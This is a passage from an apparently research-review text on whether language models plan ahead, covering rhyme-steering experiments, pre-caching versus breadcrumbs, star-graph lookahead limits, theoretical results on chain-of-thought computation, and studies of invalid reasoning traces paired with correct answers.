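A model that looks back at "wing" throughout the line could still be doing some planning, if the required sound influences its choice of earlier words. Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the first line and the final rhyming word, then letting the model complete the rest. For example, if the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every" towards a rhyme with "brick", it should complete the line with "trick" more often than chance. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme sound more often than chance. A shared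 topic might explain some of this, since a poem about darkness may lead to "night" without any plan to rhyme. That explanation is less likely for the steered lines, which followed the same first lines but led to the new sound at nearly the usual rate.

This is better evidence of backward planning than the change of rhyme alone, and it seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's result on couplets. But Hanna and Ameisen kept boosting the new sound while the model finished the line, which may have been enough to produce the rhyme whatever words came before it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the rhyme had to come from the words of the second line. However, their test also counts cases where the model prepares for the rhyme only briefly. "Golden" makes "light" likely, so the model may have begun to prepare only one word earlier.

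The studies also seem to disagree about "a" and "an" because they tested different things. Maar and colleagues tested whether steering could influence the article, and it did in all 23 models. They steered at the end of a question such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which can be answered with "an elephant" or "a whale", and the share of each article shifted to suit the new answer. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models reliably chose the right article without steering. A small model can have a weak link from noun to article and still write "a" nearly every time, and Hanna and Ameisen did find the beginnings of such a link in models that performed poorly.

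Maar and colleagues also showed that, in one case, a change of verb did not by itself explain a change in the number after it. In a question about lost keys, Gemma3 27B normally continued "Now there" with "are 3". On one prompt, steering it towards an answer of one produced "is" in 93% of cases and the number 1 in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" themselves without steering, the model never wrote 1. The steering must therefore have changed something about the answer as well as the verb, although on most of the questions it did not change the number.

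Planning a particular word is harder to demonstrate in open models than planning a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "night" and "light", they could change the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Nainani and colleagues required a feature that promotes the exact later word, so a model that had settled only on the sound would fail their test, even though it would pass the first part of Maar and colleagues' test.

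Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues found features for the couplet's sounds and for compulsion, which fits "had to grab". But the features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word. Their method is similar enough to Lindsey and colleagues' that the contrast with Haiku suggests a real difference between the models, although the comparison rests on a single prompt.

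The same small model did sometimes prepare for later tokens when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming problems that the model could solve and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. They left the other 36 unclassified, often because the later token already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing a feature produced nonsense. In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python writes as `x[1]`. Features for the "1" were already active eight tokens earlier, when the model wrote the comma needed to add the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

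The studies thus conflict mostly because researchers intervened at different tokens, disagreed on whether a sound counts as a plan, and tested the words in between differently. Some differences between models remain. Gemma-3-27B uses the line break and a much larger Llama model does not, so size alone can't explain where this mechanism appears.

### Preparing for later and helping by accident

Pretraining can teach a model to prepare for later tokens, even though the target at every position is the next token. Later positions can use earlier vectors through attention, so training on an error at a later token also changes how the network computes the earlier vectors. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two ways an earlier vector could come to contain information useful for later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something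 that doesn't help with the present token but will help later. In breadcrumbs, the network computes something for the present token that also happens to help later.

A model may compute information early because it will help predict later tokens, which is called pre-caching, or it may only reuse information it computed to predict earlier ones. One study separated the two by training models "myopically", so that errors at later tokens could not change the computation at earlier positions. A myopic model can still reuse information from earlier positions, but training does not push it to store any there for later use. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching matters.

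They first built a task in which preparation pays. The model reads a series of random numbers x, and at each position n it has to output one of two things:

yₙ = xₙ, or yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

Computing sin(10xₙ) at position n doesn't help with the output there, but it saves the network from computing ten sines at once later. Ordinary two-layer models learned to do this and had errors between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

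The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 both ways and measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual next token. The ordinary model reached 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a version given only the current token reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept most of the benefit of context without being trained to prepare for later tokens. The gap between the ordinary and myopic models grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

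*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) later found a larger gap on a different kind of text. Tiny models trained on children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Probes could recover grammatical information about equally well from both kinds of model, so the models seem to need pre-caching for something other than simple grammar. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the features that best predicted tokens a few positions ahead tended not to be the pre-cached ones. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

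That finding is an average over general text, where couplets are rare. In a similar check in *Where's the Plan?*, probes on general text predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies did. How far ahead a network prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the activity of models trained on strings from a formal grammar was related mainly to the next few tokens, while activity in path-finding problems contained a good deal of information about more distant steps.

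Pre-caching also differs from latent planning. The network that stores a sine for later is preparing without having settled on any later output. The features for "accountant" help with the current token, "an", so they count as breadcrumbs, but they also meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning. A model may therefore sometimes choose a later word first even if the gap between ordinary and myopic training is small.

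### What one planned word amounts to

Haiku's couplet clearly meets the goal and control criteria, two of the five for planning and hierarchy. The network represents an ending, and replacing "rabbit" with "green" changes the words that lead to it. Qwen-3 14B meets the same two on a smaller scale with "an accountant". Meeting both is enough to count as planning under the lenient definition. For most open models writing couplets, the evidence supports at most the claim that a required sound influences some of the words before the rhyme.

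The strict definition also requires prediction and comparison. Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, so more than one ending was available, but no experiment showed that it predicted how the line would go with each and chose between them on that basis. The link from "rabbit" to "like a" doesn't require prediction either. Training could have taught the network that comparisons often lead to animals, and it could use that association without working out how the line would end.

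The couplet comes closest to meeting the coarse-to-fine criterion because the network settles on the ending first, while the rest of the line can vary. But "rabbit" is a single word of the finished line, not a coarse version of the line that the network then fills in. Lindsey and colleagues found a representation of that word about seven words ahead, but no representation of the stages in between.

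## How many steps ahead a model can work out without writing them down

Haiku chose "rabbit" about seven words before writing it, but that did not require seven steps of reasoning. Other choices do require a long series of steps, each depending on the one before. To pick the right corridor at the entrance of a maze, for example, you may have to follow it through every turn in order. Researchers study this kind of lookahead with path-finding problems, in which they can set the exact number of steps.

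### A first move that depends on the far end

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced a path-finding problem on star graphs. A star graph has a start node in the middle and several branches of equal length. Here is a small one:

```
           12 --- 3 --- 9   (goal)
          /
(start)  5 ---- 7 --- 14 --- 2
          \
           1 ---- 8 --- 11
```

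The model does not receive the drawing, only a shuffled list of connections followed by the start and the goal:

`14 2, 5 12, 8 11, 3 9, 5 1, 7 14, 12 3, 1 8, 5 7; start 5, goal 9`

The model has to find the path from 5 to 9. The hard part is choosing whether to go first to 12, 7 or 1. All three look alike from the start because each has one further connection and every branch is equally long. The numbers are random and change from graph to graph, so memorizing earlier graphs doesn't help. A model that guesses the first move will be right a third of the time.

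Working backwards from the goal is easiest. The list connects 9 to 3, 3 to 12 and 12 to 5, so the first move from 5 is to 12. Each lookup needs the result of the one before. Working forwards is harder because the model has to follow all three branches until one reaches 9.

The task therefore tests the prediction criterion, because the model must work out where a move leads before making it. It doesn't test comparison, because a model that works backwards never has alternatives to compare. It doesn't test hierarchy either, because every step is at the same level of detail.

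### How training can teach a shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write the whole path (5 12 3 9 in this example), and the models failed. They attribute the failure to training rather than to the better-known concern that errors compound during generation. During training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones. Once it has "5 12", it can find the next node by looking for the connection that begins with 12, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

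Models learn this shortcut quickly, and the later nodes then provide no further training signal. Only the first node still requires lookahead, and one wrong lookup anywhere in the trace usually makes the answer wrong, so a nearly correct procedure scores no better than a bad one. As in a search for a plan, the number of possible combinations multiplies with every step. With ten candidate operations per step, training may have to search through 1,000 combinations for three steps and ten million for seven.

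Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a pretrained GPT-2 Large and two smaller networks that they trained from scratch, one of which, Mamba, does not use attention. The models learned to reproduce up to 200,000 training paths perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked the first node no better than chance. When given a random neighbour of the start as the first move, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not the goal was there.

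Reversing the answer, so that it reads 9 3 12 5, made the task easy, because the model can then find each node with a single lookup. The researchers also hid the correct earlier nodes during training, which makes the shortcut impossible. This worked only on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned the nodes nearest the goal first. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that stories pose a similar problem, though they did not test this. If a novel's resolution relies on a backstory, a model that always sees the backstory first could learn to write resolutions without learning to prepare for them.

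The shortcut does not directly cause the failure. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained small models to give only the first node, so there were no later nodes for a shortcut to predict. The models still failed in all eleven runs for each number of branches. Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same, and they argue that the shortcut harms training by using up the information in the rest of the path.

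Frydenlund also found a version of the task that models could learn with ordinary next-token training. When the prompt gave the start and goal first and listed each branch's connections in order, all runs succeeded. When the connections were shuffled, the models failed again. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in piecing the branches together.

### What easy cases make possible

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got models to look much further ahead by changing the training problems. They trained small six-layer models to predict only the next node on the way to a goal, using more varied graphs in which paths can split and rejoin. Random graphs of this kind usually require only one or two steps of lookahead, and a model trained on them did poorly on problems that required more. The researchers then made every lookahead from 1 to 20 steps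 equally common in the training problems. A model trained on this mixture was nearly perfect on new problems at every depth. When the mixture stopped at 12 steps, the model could also handle 13 and 14, but no more.

To see how the models did it, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and measured the effect on the output. The results fit a method in which each node's vector stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. In the example above, the vector for 12 would first contain 3, and the vector for 3 would contain 9. One merge would then record that 12 leads to 9. On a longer branch, the range can double with each layer, from one step to two, four and eight.

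As Saparov and colleagues increased the number of nodes in the graphs, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger models did not learn the task more reliably. They conclude that increasing scale alone will not produce robust search. But all their models were small, and they allow that much larger ones might behave differently.

The number of layers does not seem to be the obstacle at these depths. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied transformers, the layered design with attention that most language models use. They proved that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can choose its next move by looking

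1 + 2^(k−3)

steps ahead. Eight layers are enough for 33 steps, provided the vectors are long enough for the number of nodes. Ma and Sojoudi also proved that two-layer transformers can learn to search from a suitable set of examples. However, those models write down every move of the search, including the dead ends, so this second proof does not show that training would find the deep unwritten lookahead.

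### A ceiling when every problem is equally hard

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained each model on star graphs of a single depth and asked only for the first node, so a model could not learn to trace three steps on the way to tracing four. They began with three steps, as in the example above, and went one step deeper each time the model did better than guessing, starting again from the original model at each new depth. They left out two-step graphs, where the answer is the node next to the goal.

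They used graphs with two, three, four, five and ten branches. Because guessing is easier with fewer branches, they converted accuracy into a measure called skill. With k branches,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A skill of 0 means accuracy no better than guessing, and a skill of 1 means perfect accuracy. For example, an accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model passed a depth if its skill at that depth was clearly above 0 for at least one number of branches.

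| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Training from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Further training on 10,000 graphs | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-8B | Further training on 10,000 graphs | 4 steps |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Further training on 2,000 graphs | 4 steps |
| Qwen3-32B | Further training on 2,000 graphs | 5 steps |
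| GPT-4o | Further training on 100 graphs | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

The small transformer's skill fell abruptly, from 1.00 on three-step graphs with two to five branches to about 0 on all four-step graphs. At both depths it usually began by learning to name any neighbour of the start. Its accuracy then jumped to nearly 100% on three-step graphs, but at four steps it memorised the training graphs and kept guessing on new ones. Increasing its layers from eight to 16 or 32 made no difference. This failure at four steps also helps explain the earlier ones, since Frydenlund's graphs had four steps.

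Larger models gained more in breadth than in depth. Qwen2.5-7B solved three-step graphs with ten branches, which the small transformer could not, but it too failed at four steps. Results at the five-step limit were erratic. GPT-4o solved five-step graphs with two, three, five and ten branches, but failed with four. Qwen3-32B solved them with four and five branches, but failed with two, three and ten. A lack of capacity would not explain why GPT-4o succeeded with ten branches but failed with four. More likely, models only sometimes learn the method during training.

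GPT-5.4's figure of seven steps comes from a different kind of test. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis could not train this model, so they switched off its written reasoning and tested it with prompts alone. Its average skill fell gradually, from 0.82 at five steps to 0.63 at six, so it was already unreliable before seven, and at eight they could no longer distinguish it from guessing. Training may still take it beyond seven, because the other models did at least as well with training as with examples in the prompt. Newer models may also reach further than GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026.

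The trained models could handle more steps than they could learn through direct training. After training only on five-step graphs, Qwen3-32B did better than guessing on graphs of up to eight steps, while models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did. When Qwen2.5-7B failed on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch, so it had found the right branch but had not traced it all the way back.

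Xu, Jettkant and Ruis then trained the models to write the trace, from the goal back to the first node. All four Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and solved twenty-step graphs almost perfectly. Each written node takes one lookup and has its own training signal, so the models no longer have to learn the whole procedure at once.

In Saparov and colleagues' experiments, small models still struggled with larger graphs even when they wrote out a search. But the search required them to keep track of visited nodes and decide where to go next, while tracing a star graph backwards involves no decisions.

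### Being able to do something and learning to do it

To reconcile these results, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis distinguish capacity from discovery. A network has the capacity for a strategy if some setting of its parameters would carry it out, and training discovers the strategy if it reaches such a setting. A model trained on problems of mixed depths can learn to do one lookup on the easy problems and then to repeat it, while a model trained on a single depth, with no credit for partial success, has to find the entire chain at once.

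Xu, Jettkant and Ruis first taught the small transformer to write the whole trace, then removed the written steps one by one as training continued. It eventually solved six-step graphs with two branches while writing only the answer, twice the depth it had reached before. With three or more branches it still failed beyond three steps, which they attribute to its limited capacity. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between training methods on star graphs. Two small Qwen3 models managed only two and three steps when they learned from answers alone, but 18 and 15 when training also guided their internal activity at each step.

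The ceilings of five and seven steps therefore show how far models got with answers alone or a few examples, and provide little evidence of what such networks could represent. More data might raise the ceilings, especially for GPT-4o, which had only 100 training graphs, but extra data did not get the open models past their limits.

Ordinary pretraining mixes easy and hard problems, so it might teach deeper lookahead than training at one depth, but the available evidence suggests that it does so slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained models on questions about birth years. When the answer took one step, every model scored at least 99.1%. When the model had to go through a second person without naming them, most models scored close to chance. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background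 text removed most of their advantage. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

These depths are hard to translate into the steps of an agent's work. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis point out that real tasks often contain local clues, which a star graph deliberately lacks. For example, an error message may name the faulty file and spare the agent some lookahead. Seven lookups would not cover every command in a 36-step bug repair, but a coarse plan to search, edit and test has only three parts. The star-graph experiments don't show whether a network can look ahead over such coarse steps.

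### What a network anticipates while it reasons in writing

A model that writes out its reasoning could still have worked out the answer beforehand. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for signs of this in 12 tasks, using a probing method they call Tele-Lens. They recorded each model's internal vectors throughout its reasoning traces and trained probes on them to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the length of the trace. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning.

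In the parity task, the model counts how often a certain digit appears in a sequence and answers whether the count is even or odd. When the smaller model had counted up to the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94. The entire sequence was in the prompt from the beginning, so looking one step ahead from the second-to-last digit would have been enough to find the answer, but the probes found no sign that either model did this.

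In another task, the model must determine whether two points in a list of connections belong to the same loop. Here too, the answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

For general-knowledge questions, however, probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the trace. On almost every task, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave without written reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of reasoning the network has already completed.

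The impression was still useful for deciding when Qwen3-32B could skip its reasoning. The researchers had it do so when the probe was confident at the start, which happened on 16.2% of the questions in a common-sense test and never in the parity task. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

The probes had little success predicting the steps that lead to the answer. In the smaller model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy then declined in most tasks. Probes predicted the length of the trace well in the parity task, where traces are longer simply because longer sequences take longer to count, but poorly in the loop task, where the length depends on how far apart the two points are.

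A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful intervention, because the network may hold the information in a form the probe cannot read. Working out the answer one step early also does not help a model that is about to count the last digit. The experiments therefore suggest that these models anticipated little while writing, but do not show that they were incapable of anticipating more.

### Correct paths the model does not write

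Small models do prepare further ahead for path-finding than for a formal grammar, as *Internal Planning in Language Models* found. To measure this, the researchers compressed the activity before the first output token into a code A and the activity at a later token into a code B. They then estimated the mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

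I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes, and the result is zero if A and B are independent. The compression affects the values, so only comparisons within the same experiment are meaningful.

In the shorter path-finding task, the model had to find two nodes between a fixed start and a fixed goal. Before it produced any output, its activity contained more information about the second node than about the first, as you would expect if it had worked backwards from the goal.

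Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and one false path, with no intermediate nodes in common. When the model wrote a correct path, the researchers measured how much information its earlier activity contained about the other two. On the shorter problems, it contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the false one. On longer problems, with four nodes to find, the ratio was only 1.45, and the share of correct answers fell from 92% to 60%. Training the model to predict several tokens at once raised the ratio on the longer problems to 1.82 and the share of correct answers to 85%.

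This result is relevant to the comparison criterion because the model had two options available to compare, but it does not show that the model compared them. Saparov and colleagues' models stored which nodes could be reached from which, and a network that did the same would have information about both correct paths even if it never compared them. Both paths were the same length and equally correct, so there was no basis for preferring one. The researchers measured the information about the unused path but did not change it to see whether the model's choice would change.

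## What writing the steps down adds

Models that could solve star graphs of only a few steps without writing solved twenty-step graphs once they learned to write down each node. Writing gives a network more computation, and it may also give it an argument or a plan to follow. Researchers have proved much about the extra computation but disagree about whether models follow what they write. The disagreement matters more for planning, because a written plan that the model does not follow fails the control criterion.

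### How a token extends the computation

Within a forward pass, each layer's results go only to later layers, so the first nine layers of a sixteen-layer network can't use the ninth layer's output. A longer prompt gives the network more positions to process in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps.

Writing a token gets around this limit. The token chosen after the last layer becomes an input to the first, so all sixteen layers can build on it. The text also serves as working memory, since every later pass takes it as input.

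Suppose five cups are lined up in the order A B C D E, someone swaps pairs of them by position, and a model must give the final order. If the model writes down its steps, it can record the order after each swap.

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 1 and 2 | B C E D A |
| 2 and 5 | B A E D C |
| 4 and 5 | B A E C D |
| 1 and 4 | C A E B D |

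Each row depends only on the previous row and one swap, so the steps don't get harder as the number of swaps grows.

Without written steps, the network has to combine all the swaps in one pass. Their order matters, since doing the first two in reverse gives E B A D C instead of C B E D A. The network can still save time by merging swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement while it merges 3 and 4 into another, then merging the results. Six swaps take three rounds of merging, and 1,000 swaps take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the network's number of layers stays fixed.

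Counting the swaps helps a little because it rules out half the possible orders. Five cups can be arranged in 120 orders, and an even number of swaps can produce only 60 of them, while an odd number can produce only the other 60. That still leaves 60 orders to guess from.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested small transformers on nearly this task. They built each problem from the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, so counting did not help. Four-layer models that had learned to write the running result were always right on series of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

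Other models learned to follow rearrangements without writing the steps down, although their training supplied the correct running result at every position. In one pass, models with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110.

### How many written steps a problem needs

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of steps t that it writes before answering a question of length n. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their main result is

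TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

Any problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in t steps can also be solved by some transformer with t written steps. A Turing machine can also imitate the transformer without taking vastly longer.

| Written steps | If n = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Count and compare, but not follow the cups when the series is long |
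| log n | about 10 | Little more; Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where this helps |
| n | 1,000 | Follow the cups, or imitate any other machine with a fixed number of states |
| n² | 1,000,000 | Determine whether a route leads from one point in a network of one-way connections to another |
| Any fixed power of n | | Solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

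Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer. Each attention head gives equal weight to its best matches and none to the rest, no position attends to itself, and the network can rescale selected parts of a vector. The precision of its numbers also grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The negative results rely on standard conjectures in complexity theory, such as that no fixed number of layers can handle cup series of every length.

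In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for numbers of fixed precision. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of T logic gates in T written steps, where T is any polynomial in the input's length, if the size of its vectors grows with the logarithm of that length. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Feng and colleagues with showing earlier that transformers can solve a particular arithmetic problem with written steps but probably not without them. Feng and colleagues also covered dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Planners can use it to compute the value V of each state in the earlier formula.

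Some planning problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. Twenty true-or-false facts describe 1,048,576 possible states, and each additional fact doubles that number. A model may therefore need far more steps than any fixed power of the length of the problem's description. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on written steps. Erol and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an unrestricted task network has a plan, so transformers could not do so even with unlimited steps.

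More recent work asks how few steps are enough. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, studied transformers in which each attention head reads a single position. To multiply two numbers, find a median or determine whether a series contains an odd number of ones, such a transformer needs at least a number of steps proportional to the input's length. To find out whether a route exists in a network without loops, it needs on the order of

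|E| log |V|

steps, where |E| is the number of connections and |V| the number of points. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that these minimums are close to what is known to be sufficient. They do depend on the kind of attention, however. Ordinary attention can average over many positions, which lets it count. He and colleagues' models could add long series of numbers on a 60-hour clock without writing anything.

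He and colleagues also proved that a fixed number of written tokens does not remove the limit, because running a fixed stack of layers a fixed number of times is equivalent to a taller fixed stack. So no training method can compress the reasoning for long cup problems into a few tokens. But longer traces are not always better. *Reasoning about Reasoning* cites a finding that longer traces tend to be less accurate in mathematics and science, and a model in which errors accumulate as the trace grows. The finding may also reflect harder questions producing both longer traces and more mistakes.

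These theorems describe what networks can compute, but networks may not learn all of it in training. Models that He and colleagues trained to write only every second running result, or fewer, did no better than guessing. Yet four-layer models had followed about 30 rearrangements in one pass when training helped them at every position, so they could probably have combined two at a time. When the researchers posed the same problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations with its written reasoning and at most 3% without it. A network with dozens of layers should be able to combine four rotations in one pass, so it more likely failed because it had never learned to.

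### Three claims about a written trace

People who say that a model "thinks in writing" may mean that writing gives the model more computation, that the text's meaning guides the answer, or that the text reports the model's reasons. In the cups example, if erasing the written rows makes the final order wrong, the model needed something in them. If you change a row from "C B A D E" to "C A B D E" and the final order changes to match, the row's meaning guided the answer. If the model copied the final order from an answer key while writing plausible rows, the rows don't report how it got the answer.

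The evidence that models need the written steps is strong for ordinary mathematics problems. He et al. let four open reasoning models finish their reasoning traces, then replaced the traces with filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the harder AIME 2024 contest.

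Shuffling the sentences of a trace lowered scores by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered them as much as erasing the trace. A finished trace usually contains the answer, and the model only has to find the sentence that states it, so the small effect of shuffling sentences doesn't show that the order of the argument is unimportant. Given only the first quarter of each trace, Qwen3-32B solved 13% of the AIME problems, and the answer appeared in 16% of the shortened traces. With three quarters, the figures were 60% and 68%. These experiments show that the model read its answer from the text, but they provide little evidence about whether earlier sentences guided later ones while it was writing.

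Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that writing the steps down improves accuracy but object to calling the text reasoning or thinking. Training that rewards only the final answer does not require the text to be a valid argument. The text could work as an addition to the prompt that happens to make a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of it. Kambhampati and colleagues also consider it harmful to treat the text as reasoning, citing a study in which people who saw a model's trace were more likely to accept its wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

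DeepSeek-R1 is an open reasoning model whose developers drew attention to an "aha moment" in its traces. People say "aha" when they have just realised something, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no inner state that could change in this way, because the only difference between one forward pass and the next is that "aha" has been added to the input. They are right about the input, but their conclusion doesn't follow. A network's vectors can hold information that isn't yet in the text, as Haiku's did for "rabbit" at the line break, and such information could also lead a model to write "aha". Researchers would have to intervene on the network to find out whether it did.

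They accept that some passages may happen to make sense to a reader, but deny that a user can rely on this. Their position does not cover commands to tools, which have effects outside the model.

### Training on the wrong traces

Their main evidence comes from mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through grids of 30 by 30 cells. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells it could explore next and scores each cell n by

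f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and h(n) estimates the number of moves left by adding the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest score and adds its neighbours to the list until it reaches the goal. Its trace is close to ideal evidence of planning, because the algorithm works out where moves lead and compares alternatives before it selects a path, and a program can check every line of the trace.

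The researchers trained some models on correct traces. For others, they paired each maze with the trace of a different maze but kept the correct path as the answer. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they solved 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for models trained on correct traces. Models trained only on the paths solved 10.0%. On another type of maze, which could contain loops, models trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct traces.

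Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1% on the mazes with loops, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. Trace length also didn't indicate how hard a problem was. Kambhampati and colleagues report that a model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces for grids with open space between start and goal.

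A model can therefore benefit from writing out what looks like a search without using it as one. It is unclear why irrelevant traces helped so much. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one, since accuracy dipped when they mixed correct and swapped traces. The network may also have used the extra positions to work on the real maze internally, but the experiment didn't test this.

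The advantage disappeared on another task. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, trained small models on artificial school arithmetic. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs of each kind in a manatee, and the model must work out the number of organs per marsh. The difficulty depends on how many operations the answer requires.

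| Task | No traces in training | Correct traces | Traces from other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Arithmetic, up to 15 operations | 87.6% | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Arithmetic, exactly 15 operations | 24.7% | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| Arithmetic, 20 operations | 18.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% |

The model trained on swapped traces did well on short problems, but so did the one without traces, so the irrelevant text gave no benefit there. On long problems, both did little better than always answering zero, which would score about 15% in arithmetic, while the model with correct traces kept most of its accuracy. The content of the text clearly matters when each step needs the result of earlier ones, as the theorems would lead you to expect.

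The text doesn't have to be readable, though. Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace. The trained model wrote similar jumbles and never produced a valid trace, but it solved 75% of the fifteen-operation problems. The names and numbers were still in the text, and the model could use them when it wrote the intact sentences at the end.

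Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote incorrect ones. On problems as hard as the hardest in training, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. On problems of 23 operations, well beyond their training, 31.6% did. In about half of these invalid traces, the arithmetic was right but a step used the wrong quantities, which a reader would notice only by checking the step against the problem. When the maze models worked on the type of maze they had trained on, about 98% of correct answers came with a valid trace for mazes without loops, but only 81% for mazes with loops. One bad line made a trace invalid, even in a trace of perhaps thousands of tokens. Correct answers therefore usually come with valid traces on familiar problems, but less often on harder ones.

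These arithmetic problems also test the goal criterion. Ye and colleagues, who designed them, had found that models calculate only the quantities the question requires, and took this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues point out that in training the question always concerned the last quantity in the chain, so a model could simply calculate everything leading to it. When they asked about an earlier quantity instead, the model sometimes kept calculating towards the last one. On twenty-operation problems, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in a version with more irrelevant facts it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%.

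They conclude that short solutions don't show planning. Their figures seem to support a milder conclusion, since at least nine in ten correct answers still contained only the steps the new question required. The model usually changed its steps when the goal changed, with some bias towards the goal it had seen in training.

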